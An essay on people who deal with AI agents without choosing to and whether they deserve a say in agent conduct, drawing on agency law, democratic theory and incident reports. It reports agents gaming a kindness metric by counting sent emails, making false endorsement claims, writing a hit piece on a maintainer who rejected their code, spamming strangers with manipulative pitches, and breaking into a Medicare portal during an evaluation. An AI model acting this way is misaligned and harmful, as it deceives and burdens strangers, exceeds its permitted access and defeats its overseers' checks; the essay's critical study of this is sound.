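# People who deal with AI agents without choosing to, and their claim to a say in how agents behave

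## Agents, principals and the people on the other side

An AI agent is an AI system that acts in the world for someone, such as by sending messages or buying goods, with little step-by-step supervision. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that agents, unlike chatbots, deal directly with services and people other than their users. They also note that an agent can work from a loose instruction, while ordinary programs need exact ones. If a traveller asks for somewhere quiet by the sea for under £100 a night, for example, the agent can look up a dozen places, write to several, bargain and book.

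Ordinary consumers now use such agents. PYMNTS's *AI Travel Agents Give Hotels a New Guest to Impress* (2026) describes travellers using them to search for, compare and book hotel stays. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurants were having trouble with automated reservation requests as Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the country. The restaurants had not chosen to deal with an AI, and neither have the many other people and businesses that agents email, negotiate with and buy from. It is an open question whether such people can claim only safety from harm or also some say in how agents behave towards them.

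A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the agent should follow. An agent often has several. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts itself as one, along with the companies that build products on Claude and the people who use those products. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how the models should behave, says that Claude should give weight to the instructions of principals, but to the interests of third parties, meaning everyone else.

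A counterparty is a person or business, other than the agent's principal, that an agent contacts, bargains with or transacts with. A bystander is affected by an agent's action without having any dealings with it. The difference matters because a counterparty can, at least in principle, refuse to deal with the agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a registry of legal entities to stand behind AI agents, relies partly on the possibility that counterparties in high-stakes deals will refuse an agent that could not pay for the damage it does. Bystanders have no deal to refuse, and the paper concedes that this market pressure does nothing for a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle or a neighbour whose property a drone damages.

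### A guesthouse with 60 enquiries a day

Suppose the owner of a small guesthouse receives 60 enquiries a day from strangers' agents, which ask for prices, haggle and cancel. Replying takes three minutes each, or three hours a day, and most of the enquiries come to nothing. No single traveller has acted unreasonably. Each wanted a good room at a good price and sent one agent, which wrote to many guesthouses because sending another message takes almost no effort. The owner is a counterparty to these agents. If an agent books the last room for a weekend and cancels on Thursday, a family that phoned before then and was turned away is a bystander.

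This owner is imaginary, but Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* that a real one, Dave Strauss, told one booking bot never to call again. Strauss co-owns the restaurant Bouchon Racine and answers its phone himself.

### What agency law does for the third party

Common-law courts developed the law of agency to govern what happens when one person sends another to bargain for them. It covers the principal, the agent (here a human being) and the third party with whom the agent deals. American lawyers usually cite it from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under its definition, agency begins when the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The third party agrees to nothing at this stage and may not know about the arrangement.

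Yet much of agency law exists to protect third parties. *Agents Aren’t Agents*, a paper on how badly agency law fits AI, describes this protection as a major but often overlooked goal. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that without it, principals could keep the bargains that turned out well and disown the rest. Nobody would then rely on an agent's word, and principals would lose the use of agents altogether. This argument supports protecting third parties because commerce needs their confidence, but it gives them no say in how agents should behave.

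An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has asked, plus whatever the agent reasonably understands the request to include. The third party cannot see what was asked or how the agent understood it. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) explain to computer scientists the two legal doctrines that deal with this problem. Under apparent authority, a contract binds the principal if the principal gave the third party reason to believe that the agent could make it, for instance by giving the agent a senior job title and business cards, even if the agent had no actual authority. The principal carries this risk because the principal controls those appearances. Under the warranty of authority, the law treats anyone who claims to act for a principal as promising that they have the authority to do so. A third party who loses money because the claim was false can sue the agent.

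Suppose a traveller writes to a guesthouse that her secretary will arrange her stay, and privately tells the secretary to pay no more than £100 a night. If the secretary agrees to £120 a night for three nights, the traveller still owes the guesthouse £360. Now suppose she never wrote, and an acquaintance made the booking without her permission. She owes nothing, but he has broken the warranty of authority and the owner can recover the loss from him. An agent who does not reveal who the principal is, or that there is one, becomes a party to the contract and is liable under it, so the owner has someone to sue in each of these cases.

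Part of this no longer works when software takes the secretary's place. A program has no money and no fear of a lawsuit, so the warranty of authority and the rule that makes a secretive agent liable are worth nothing against it. Desai and Riedl therefore treat agency law as a list of harms for designers to prevent, not as rules that can be applied directly to software. *Agents Aren’t Agents* looks for a person or company to stand in for the human agent and finds too many candidates, since the firm that trained the model, the firm that hosts it, the developer of the product and the user all influence what the software does. The paper favors treating the company that provides the service as the legal agent, with full responsibility.

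The owner would still have to find that company. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains why this is hard. The recipient sees only the agent's behaviour, and although the vendor holds logs that tie each session to an account, it cannot efficiently identify the right session from an outside complaint. Chan and colleagues propose binding agents to a legal identity, much as a number plate ties a car to a driver. An intermediary could keep the name confidential until someone needed redress. The researchers accept that users would still lose some privacy under any such scheme.

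Riedl and Desai trace the neglect of third parties to the way computer scientists define an agent. The standard model has two parties, the programmer or user who sets an objective and the agent that pursues it. The agent is rational if it selects the action with the best expected score on that objective. The definition does not cover whether anyone else knows that a principal exists, or who it is. This criticism is fair to the textbooks but less fair to recent practice. Chan and colleagues write repeatedly about what counterparties need, and Askell and colleagues tell Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, without representing its interests.

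Riedl and Desai also think that online commerce already fills much of the gap. A seller asks for a card number, and a financial institution vouches for payment and can often reverse a purchase that the agent had no authority to make. This reversal, called a chargeback, helps the principal, not the seller. Under apparent authority the traveller owed the guesthouse £360, but with a chargeback she may get the money back at the guesthouse's expense.

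The payment system also doesn't cover an agent that has not yet reached the point of paying. Riedl and Desai acknowledge that an agent can make promises and negotiate before anyone checks whom it works for. Most of the guesthouse's 60 enquiries come before any payment, and agency law is little help with them either. It settles who owes what under a contract and who pays when an agent commits a legal wrong, but a polite enquiry that leads nowhere ordinarily involves no contract and no legal wrong.

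### Who sets the rules for agents

Conduct norms, meaning rules or defaults about how agents should behave, come from five places.

- A model specification is a developer's published document on how its AI models should behave. The developer decides what goes into it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is one, and *Claude’s Constitution* is another.
- The deployer's instructions come from the company that puts an agent into use, such as the owner of a travel app. Askell and colleagues compare this company to a business that takes on a worker from a staffing agency, where the agency's norms of conduct outrank the business's orders. The traveller's own request then operates within the limits that both have set.
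- An agent protocol is a shared technical standard for how agents identify themselves, connect to services, communicate or pay. Technology firms and standards bodies write these. One that *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists is A2A, for communication between agents, whose version 1.0 the Linux Foundation released in March 2026. Chan and colleagues liken training a model to driving lessons, and shared infrastructure of this sort to traffic lights.
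- Law comes from legislators, regulators and courts. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, gives people who interact with an AI system a right to know that they are doing so.
- Recipients make rules of their own. The restaurant booking platform Resy has banned bots outright, according to Faisal.

The guesthouse owner writes the recipient's rules and, as one voter among millions, has very little influence over the law. Other people set the rest of the rules. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI, developers and users give the instructions, and everyone else is someone the models should not seriously harm.

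The owner's own rules are also weaker than they look. Suppose the owner adds a line to every reply asking agents not to write again. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to treat instructions in emails and documents as information, not as commands. This default guards against third parties who, as OpenAI warns, hide malicious instructions in websites. An agent that obeyed every stranger would be useless to its principal and dangerous to others. But the same default means the owner's request has only the weight that the developer, the deployer or the user has decided to give it.

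### Protection, contestation and input

Protection means that other people design safeguards for a person's interests. One example is the European disclosure duty, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets as extending beyond the user to the person who receives an agent's email and may not know that an AI system is involved. If the duty works, the guesthouse owner learns which enquiries come from software. But the owner had no say in choosing that safeguard over another, such as a limit on how many guesthouses one agent may write to.

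Contestation is the power to challenge an action or rule and get an answer, without a share in making the rule. An Air Canada customer used this power by going to a civil tribunal in British Columbia after the airline refused to honour a discount offered by its chatbot, a simpler system than an agent. As Desai and Riedl recount, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", and the tribunal rejected the argument. The customer got a binding answer but no say in the chatbot's later instructions.

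Comparable routes are hard to find for people affected by AI agents. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Thirty clearly showed effects on third parties. Only one clearly described a way to challenge an action and obtain review or a remedy, and it dealt with contestable AI in general, not with a working agent. One researcher did most of the coding, and the count leaves out any procedures that companies do not publish. Somebody in the owner's position, though, would get little help from a complaints procedure that outsiders cannot see.

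Input is a share in making or revising conduct norms, and it ranges from consultation to a vote. The external reviewers whom Anthropic thanks for their feedback on *Claude's Constitution* had the weakest form of input. An association of small hoteliers would have had the same if it had commented on the passage about negotiations before Anthropic adopted it. A vote on the body that revises an agent protocol would be a much stronger form. Input and protection can each exist without the other. A developer might cap the number of enquiries without consulting any hoteliers, and hoteliers who have a vote might be outvoted.

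The first question about the guesthouse is whether the companies and travellers behind the agents owe the owner anything more than protection. Arguably they don't, since the owner opened a business to the public, published an email address, and probably wants fewer pointless enquiries rather than a say in how agents behave. But whoever designs the safeguards also decides which harms are worth preventing, and a company whose customers are the travellers may not count three hours of wasted replies among them.

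The other part of the question is what grounds the owner's claim to more, if there is one. It may be enough that agents affect the owner's interests, or perhaps only people who are subject to a rule can claim a share in making it. The 60 enquiries clearly affect the owner, but the owner is free to delete them, so it is much less clear that anyone's rules bind the owner.

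## Recorded cases of AI agents contacting or affecting strangers

People in the guesthouse owner's position have published the emails they received, and some of the people running the agents have released logs or explanations. Four incidents from December 2025 to September 2026 left enough evidence to work out what somebody asked an agent to do and how it affected other people. In three, agents contacted people directly. In the fourth, an agent broke into a government website, and most of the people with something at stake never dealt with the agent.

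### Thank-you emails from the AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running public experiment in which a charity, Sage, gives AI agents computers, email accounts and a group chat, and usually sets them a new goal each week. For the week of 22 December 2025, Sage asked the ten agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as possible, and told them that an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it (the instruction is preserved in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!*, 2025).

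The agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails, mostly to programmers and teachers. An agent marked an act of kindness as complete once the email appeared in its Sent folder, whether or not anybody had replied. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, extracted the log entries for one recipient, Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language. On Christmas Day, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the link for a code contribution, which reveals addresses even when people hide them on their profiles. Six minutes later, it had sent him six paragraphs of praise and was choosing the next recipient.

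Pike wrote publicly that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Dan Abramov, another programmer, replied that spamming people "is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed the matter. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, wrote back "Stop." AI Digest mentions one warm reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada. An AI model wrote that part of AI Digest's account, which carries a warning about inaccuracies. However, Willison's logs independently confirm the emails to Pike and van Rossum.

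The recipients could complain in public or reply, though a notice at the foot of Pike's email warned that the project publishes all conversations with its agents by default. The sender's name appeared as "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw people blaming Anthropic as a result, though it had no part in running the experiment.

The project responded quickly to the complaints. On 26 December Adam Binksmith, one of its co-creators, told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first, and added this rule to their standing instructions. Binksmith thought the emails had wasted very little time but conceded that the rule should have come sooner. Willison had a more basic objection to letting agents email strangers without any human review, which the project later partly met. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that agents must now submit the recipient and text of any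 approach to the staff, who approve it only if they judge that it offers the recipient substantial value. The staff found that agents often overestimated this value or ignored it.

### An attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he turned down a code change from an AI agent named MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human to be involved in contributions. The agent responded with a blog post about him and linked to it from the discussion. Willison (2026) quotes the comment that accompanied the link, "Judge the code, not the coder," in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a short note that takes its title from Shambaugh's own account. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent used Shambaugh's past contributions to argue in the post that he had acted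 out of ego and fear of competition.

Nobody seems to have told the agent to write the hit piece about Shambaugh. The person running it came forward anonymously some days later, and Shambaugh published their statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. They had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, offer the fixes to the projects and blog about the work. When the agent reported a comment from someone, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for personal agents that keeps a description of the agent's personality in a file the agent can edit. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to hold strong opinions, not to "stand down" and not to be an asshole.

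It is unclear how far the operator can be believed. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without the operator's direction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. The timing supports the first possibility, because the code change, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. But the operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward and has good reason to play down their part. Their statement also contains the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", though this is probably a slip for "did not", given the denials on either side of it. Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference to people in his position which explanation is right, but it would matter to anyone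 deciding whether the operator was careless or malicious.

Shambaugh had to write several long posts to answer an accusation that software had produced in hours. In one post, he estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then ran a story containing quotations he had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* adds that he went public at "tremendous cost to his privacy".

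Shambaugh could reject the code and publish his own version of events, but he could not find out who was responsible. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent apologized but left the attack up, and it kept offering code to other projects. Shambaugh could ask the operator to shut it down only because the operator, a stranger, chose to get in touch. After he asked, the agent's account on the code-hosting site GitHub became inactive.

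### Sales pitches from iLands

iLands is a platform on which people create agents that look for paid work. The agents can spend what they earn on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for the use of their models. In August and September 2026 these agents sent unsolicited offers to journalists, lawyers and academics. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, lists some of the services on sale, which included a fact-check for $20, descriptions of street-view pictures, and reports on footage from surveillance cameras that cities had left exposed on the internet.

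The founder, Kaixin Tang, said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. That may be true, but the platform gives agents a reason to send cold emails without being ordered to, because it charges them for everything they do and lets them earn the money back from strangers. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a message in which an agent named Yun described a token budget that "drains with every action" and called looking for work "a survival mechanic".

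Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who writes about AI consciousness, first noticed the emails on 9 September and told Koebler that he had received about 40 in a week. Nearly all opened by mentioning his research, and most asked for money, as a donation or as pay for work. Ernie Smith, a freelance writer, got more than a dozen in three days. He complains in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) that he was losing working hours to software offering to do his research for about $25 a time.

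As with the guesthouse's enquiries, the problem is the total number of messages. One of these agents sent DB Pro, a maker of database software, an email that was well informed about the product and promised "no follow-up spam". That agent might have kept its promise, but it could not make the promise for the other agents.

Recipients could delete the messages, filter them or complain. Smith asked Tang for comment and got no answer. Sebo complained on X, and Tang apologised to him there, acknowledged the burden on recipients and said that iLands had added an unsubscribe option. Koebler confirmed that the unsubscribe link exists and can stop all emails from the platform. But it helps only after a first message has arrived, and every recipient has to find and use it. Tang said the company was also reviewing limits on how many emails agents send and ways to stop several agents from writing to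 the same person. These measures would do more for people who have not yet complained. Codega (2026) published a further complaint on 21 September, in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*, but the email it describes dates from 11 September, so it is not evidence that the new link failed.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The task was part of OpenAI's internal training and evaluation. On 18 June the agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on newspaper reports and OpenAI's account, says the agent made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without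 an account or password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. In all, OpenAI's models accessed the systems of four Australian agencies.

Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare site, had to deal with the breach. The Australians who depend on such agencies to keep their systems secure were bystanders. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

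Nobody in Australia could respond at first because nobody there knew about the breach. OpenAI took roughly two months to notice what its agent had done, discovering the access in mid-August while reviewing past activity after a separate incident. It then investigated for nearly four weeks before writing to a public Services Australia inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. It has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Australian government was also slow. Staff read the email on 11 September, but the agency did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays within the government.

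Once the government knew about the breach, it could get answers in a way that Shambaugh could not. Hollingworth (2026) recounts in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also named the four agencies its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and described new measures to prevent a repeat, Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

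### Five kinds of harm

Lost attention is the most common harm in these accounts and the easiest to dismiss, since deleting one email takes seconds. Phone calls are harder to ignore. Bhatt, in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, mentions an agent that reportedly rang more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. If each call took three minutes, restaurant staff spent about four hours in total answering one person's question. Bhatt points out that the people who respond most readily bear the most of this burden, which would include a guesthouse owner who answers every enquiry.

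An agent can deceive people even when it openly identifies itself as AI. Before the thank-you emails, agents in the AI Village had tried to send about 300 messages to charities and games journalists. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky found that most contained false statements. For example, the charity Heifer International had declined to use a tool that the agents had built for checking whether people qualify for benefits, but the agents later wrote to other charities that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it. Only a few dozen of the messages reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Tekofsky found no sign in the agents' written reasoning that they intended to lie, but their false claims could still mislead a charity deciding whether to trust the tool.

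Some of the deception plays on recipients' feelings. Yun, the iLands agent that emailed Tangermann's publication to plead for work, has a profile picture of what looks like a preteen child. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, describes a sharp increase in promotional emails that falsely suggest close knowledge of the recipient's work and that people have evidently told an AI to write by the hundred. A duty to disclose that the sender is an AI, which a later section covers, would not address false endorsements or manipulative pictures.

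Shambaugh suffered direct damage to his reputation. Heifer's reputation could also have suffered, because emails it had no part in used its name to recommend a tool it had turned down.

There is less evidence of lost money. Smith feared losing commissions but does not report losing any, and the iLands agents were bad at selling. Yun complained in a message of getting no orders in 26 days. The risk is more obvious for restaurants and guesthouses that hold tables or rooms for agents, since a late cancellation can leave those tables or rooms empty.

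The privacy harms vary considerably in seriousness. One agent uncovered an address that Pike had not given it, another searched Shambaugh's history for material to use against him, and OpenAI's agent reached non-public government files. If the iLands agent really was watching exposed cameras, the people it described for a fee were bystanders who had no way of knowing they were being watched. In a less dramatic example from Bhatt, someone who gives an agent access to their inbox also gives it the messages of everyone who has written to them, none of whom agreed to this.

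### How often this happens

Case reports can establish that a harm occurs and sometimes how. In the AI Village logs, for instance, agents were supposed to judge an email by whether the recipient appreciated it, but they judged it by whether it was sent, which they could achieve unaided. Estimating how often a harm occurs requires a count of all contacts, including the ones nobody minded. The AI Village comes closest to providing that count, with hundreds of emails, three well-known complaints and one warm reply. Most of the other recipients left no recorded reaction. They may have been indifferent or irritated, or a spam filter may have caught the email.

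The people in these reports are also unusual in being able to make a complaint heard. They include famous programmers, journalists and a national government. Sebo's 40 emails probably overstate what most academics received, because the agents sought him out for his work on AI consciousness. But an owner who loses three hours a day to enquiries has no audience and would be unlikely to appear in these reports.

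The number of agents that could contact strangers is growing quickly. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the company's personal agent, Muse, in a month and a half. On 2 December OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects.

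Many of these users may never let an agent write to anyone. But if one Muse account in a hundred sent one unwanted message a week, strangers would receive 100,000 unwanted messages a week.

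## The claim that anyone affected should have a say

Suppose a company that makes AI agents lets outsiders vote on how many guesthouses one agent may write to. It must first choose the voters. Guesthouse owners are obvious candidates, but travellers, hotel chains and people who have never used an agent may want a vote too, and who gets one could decide the result. The company can't settle this by holding another vote on who should vote, because it would have to choose the voters for that vote too.

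Political theorists call the question of who should be included in a democratic decision the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan argued in a 1983 essay that democracy is a method by which a group makes decisions, so it cannot determine who belongs to the group. Arrhenius's *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2004) gives the example of a treaty on Northern Ireland. The voters could be the people of Northern Ireland alone, or also those of the rest of the United Kingdom and the Irish Republic. A unionist and an Irish nationalist may both be committed democrats and still disagree about which electorate is fair.

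Using existing borders to decide who gets a say is convenient but can produce appalling results. Arrhenius imagines an American referendum on where to hold a nuclear test. The fallout would harm Americans if the test were in Nevada but only Mexicans if it were at the southern border, so the voters choose the border. If only citizens are entitled to a say, nothing is wrong with this referendum. A company that consults only its customers about its agents makes the same mistake, though a much less serious one, because the agents also burden others, such as guesthouses.

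### The principle and the reasons for it

The all-affected principle responds to the boundary problem by giving a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. It dates back at least to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all", which Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Principle*, locates in the Code of Justinian. The modern version comes mostly from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) recounts that Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but noticed almost at once that it might entitle Latin Americans to vote in US elections. A rival principle, which a later section covers, would give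 a say only to people whom a rule binds or coerces.

Whelan objected that the all-affected principle leads back to the boundary problem. Somebody has to decide who is affected, and if that decision must also be democratic, the affected people have to make it before anyone knows who they are. Arrhenius replies that investigation, rather than a vote, should settle who is affected, because the answer depends on what people's interests are and how a decision would affect them. For example, an investigation can establish that the enquiries take the guesthouse owner three hours a day.

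People will still disagree about whose interests a decision affects, and assembling a new electorate for every decision would be impractical. Arrhenius accepts both points, but treats the principle as an ideal for judging procedures rather than as a procedure. A company could therefore come closer to the ideal by consulting some guesthouse owners, even if it never listed everyone with a claim.

Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, gives two reasons why people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Decision-makers may neglect the interests of people who have no influence over them, and having influence over the decisions that shape one's life is part of being autonomous. If a company reliably protected the guesthouse owner without being asked, only the second reason would still apply, and it seems weaker for a nuisance at work than for laws that govern a person's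 whole life.

### Who counts as affected

In an influential 2007 article, Robert Goodin asked whether the principle covers only the people a decision actually affects or everyone it might affect. Suppose a developer is deciding whether its agents may phone businesses as well as email them. The guesthouse owner may spend the afternoon on the phone if the developer allows calls, but nothing changes for the owner if it doesn't. If only actual effects count, the owner is entitled to a say only if the developer allows calls, and by then the decision has been made. Goodin thought this version incoherent and preferred to include everyone a decision might affect. That would include the owner, but also almost everybody else with a phone, a difficulty the next section discusses.

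Fung thinks Goodin was too quick to reject actual effects as a basis for having a say. Organisations make many decisions, and over time it becomes clear whom they tend to affect. If a town starts building power plants whose toxic fumes drift into the next town, the neighbours gain a claim to influence its decisions. The guesthouse owner's claim would rest on the enquiries that have already arrived. The drawback is that somebody has to suffer the effects before gaining any influence. This would not have helped Scott Shambaugh until the agent's attack on him was already online.

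Fung also sets a threshold. A person should be able to influence an organisation if and only if its decisions "regularly or deeply" affect that person's important interests. Dahl's principle, extended from governments to companies, would give a say to someone who loses a few seconds deleting one email from an agent, but Fung's would not. The guesthouse owner probably passes Fung's test if one company's agents send most of the 60 enquiries. If each enquiry came from a different company's agent, each company would take up only three minutes of the owner's day. The owner would still lose three hours, but might have no claim against any of the companies.

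Suppose agents favour this guesthouse because its website is easy for software to read, and a rival down the road loses a quarter of its bookings as a result. The rival's owner is only a bystander, but the losses are regular and deep, so Fung's version would give the owner a say.

Warren's *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) limits the principle to certain kinds of interest. Following the philosopher Iris Marion Young, Warren counts effects on self-development (the growth of a person's capabilities) and self-determination (the ability to govern one's life, alone and with others). Food, housing, education and security therefore count, but missing a new film because other people bought the tickets does not. A livelihood plausibly counts too, so the rival's owner has a good claim if the lost bookings threaten the business. The first owner, who is losing time but still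 has plenty of guests, may not have one. This is odd, because the agents are pestering the first owner and have never contacted the rival.

### How much of a say

Dahl's critics and supporters also disagree about whether everyone above the threshold should have an equal say. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue that power over a decision should be proportional to a person's stake in it. They think equal votes suit the special case where stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a general election. In their view, strong feelings alone do not justify extra power, so Rob Pike's fury at his thank-you email would not have earned him a larger say.

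The two approaches give very different results for the guesthouse. If deleting an email takes five seconds, the owner loses as much time in a day as 2,160 people who each delete one. With equal votes, those people could outvote the owner by 2,160 to one. If votes were proportional to time lost, the owner's vote would count as much as all of theirs combined. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, thinks proportional influence fits best if the purpose of democracy is to add up people's interests.

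Warren finds the logic of proportional voting compelling but doubts that the public would accept it, because people see an equal vote as recognition of their equal moral worth. Warren would keep votes equal and let people with more at stake use other channels, as parents do when they join a parent-teacher association. This objection is weaker against a company's consultation on booking agents, since few people would feel that a hotelier's extra vote made them second-class citizens. Measuring the stakes would be a harder problem, because the company would have to compare the owner's hours with the rival's lost bookings and the travellers' savings, and all of them would have an incentive to exaggerate.

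People can have a say without voting. Fung holds that people influence a decision whenever their interests or preferences have some causal effect on it, even if they do nothing themselves. He suggests that the singer Bono's campaigning gave Africans with AIDS some influence, perhaps only a little, over foreign aid. By this standard, guesthouse owners might influence a developer because a trade association lobbied it, or because the developer's staff shared a professional norm against wasting strangers' time. Fung also wants substantial room for active participation. But the more that passive influence counts, the less the principle supports giving owners a share in making the rules, since protecting them well might satisfy it.

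### The suitors, the conductor and the bus

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick rejected the principle altogether in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to a woman, her answer matters greatly to all of them and to anyone else who hopes to marry one of them, yet nobody thinks they should all vote on whom she marries. The Symphony of the Air depended on its conductor, Arturo Toscanini, for its financial success, and most of its musicians would probably have had to take much worse jobs if he had retired, but this gave them no right to a say in his retirement. And if someone lends a bus to a group for a year, coming to depend on it doesn't entitle the group to a say in what happens to it next.

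Nozick argues from these cases that some ways of affecting people, such as cutting off someone's arm, violate their rights and are wrong whether or not those people have a say. Other ways are within the rights of the person acting, so nobody else is entitled to a share in the decision. Nozick doubts that the all-affected principle covers much beyond these two groups. An agent breaking into a government website, as OpenAI's did in Australia, would fall into the first group. The Australians affected needed OpenAI to prevent such intrusions, and their claim to that did not depend on having a vote.

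Fung answers by applying the principle only to organisations, so it doesn't cover a woman choosing a husband. This deals with the examples without answering the argument behind them, because if a bus company had lent the bus, its right to have it back would seem just as clear.

Warren has a better reply to the marriage case. People should have a say so that they can govern their own lives, and a vote on whom a woman marries would defeat that purpose. The same reasoning supports Toscanini's freedom to retire. It explains the bus case less well, because the borrowers may need the bus for their livelihoods while the owner merely wants it back. The owner seems entitled to it because it is the owner's property and everyone knew the loan was for a year.

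The suitors, the musicians and the borrowers all chose to get involved, but Nozick also mentions the people who hope to marry one of the suitors. They have not proposed to anyone, and they still have no say in the woman's decision. The owner of the rival guesthouse, who never chose to deal with an AI, is in much the same position. Travellers are free to stay elsewhere, and losing their custom does not entitle the owner to vote on where they go.

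### Whether developers have a right to decide alone

A developer does have this kind of right over some decisions. If it closes a booking service, the guesthouses that relied on the service for customers are in the same position as Toscanini's musicians. It is hard to see why they could insist that the service continue.

Decisions about how agents treat strangers differ from Nozick's examples, in which a woman decides about her own marriage and a lender about their own bus. A developer that lets its agents send unlimited enquiries is in effect deciding how a guesthouse owner will spend three hours of the working day. The developer owns the software, but it has no comparable claim to the guesthouse owner's time.

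A follower of Nozick could respond that anyone may write to a published address and that the owner may ignore the message. This is persuasive for a single enquiry, but no traveller decides how many enquiries the owner receives in total, while the companies behind the agents can limit the number. Nozick's examples are convincing partly because nearly everyone already agrees on who has the right to decide in them. There is no such agreement about how many messages software may send to strangers, so a developer can't win the argument just by asserting its right to decide.

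Even if the developer has no such right, that doesn't mean the owner must have a say. Nozick allows that people acting within their rights should perhaps still consider how their decisions affect others. Laura Valentini, whose argument Fung and Gray summarise, thinks that political decisions should nearly always take affected interests into account, but that being affected doesn't by itself entitle anyone to take part. The Brexit referendum greatly affected her, but she couldn't vote because she was not a British citizen. She believes she was entitled to some influence because she contributed to the cooperative arrangements that sustain the country.

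This reasoning gives more plausible results for the guesthouses. Booking agents are useful to travellers only if somebody answers their enquiries, so the owner who spends three hours a day replying contributes to the service. The rival whom the agents ignore does not, and neither does someone who deletes an unwanted email. The owner's claim would then rest on the work of replying, not only on being affected. It would also be narrower than a claim to influence AI agents in general, because it would be against the companies that profit from the replies.

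### How writers on AI have used the principle

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Right to AI* that every individual and community affected by AI systems is entitled to help shape and govern them. They distinguish this right from a right to an explanation or a right to contest a decision, because it would cover a system's objectives and how much risk is acceptable. They propose local AI councils and public audits, among other measures, and conclude that participation balances efficiency and democratic legitimacy better than leaving AI to markets or the state.

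Their statement of the right has no threshold, so it would cover even a person who deletes one email. Their argument is most convincing where AI helps to decide who gets a loan, a job or welfare payments, since almost any version of the principle would count these as weighty interests. It is less convincing for a guesthouse owner dealing with emails from agents. Still, their account shows how little influence the owner has at present. In the lowest of their four tiers of participation, people are consumers who can fill in an optional survey or feedback form. The guesthouse owner is not a consumer of the agents and may not even receive the form.

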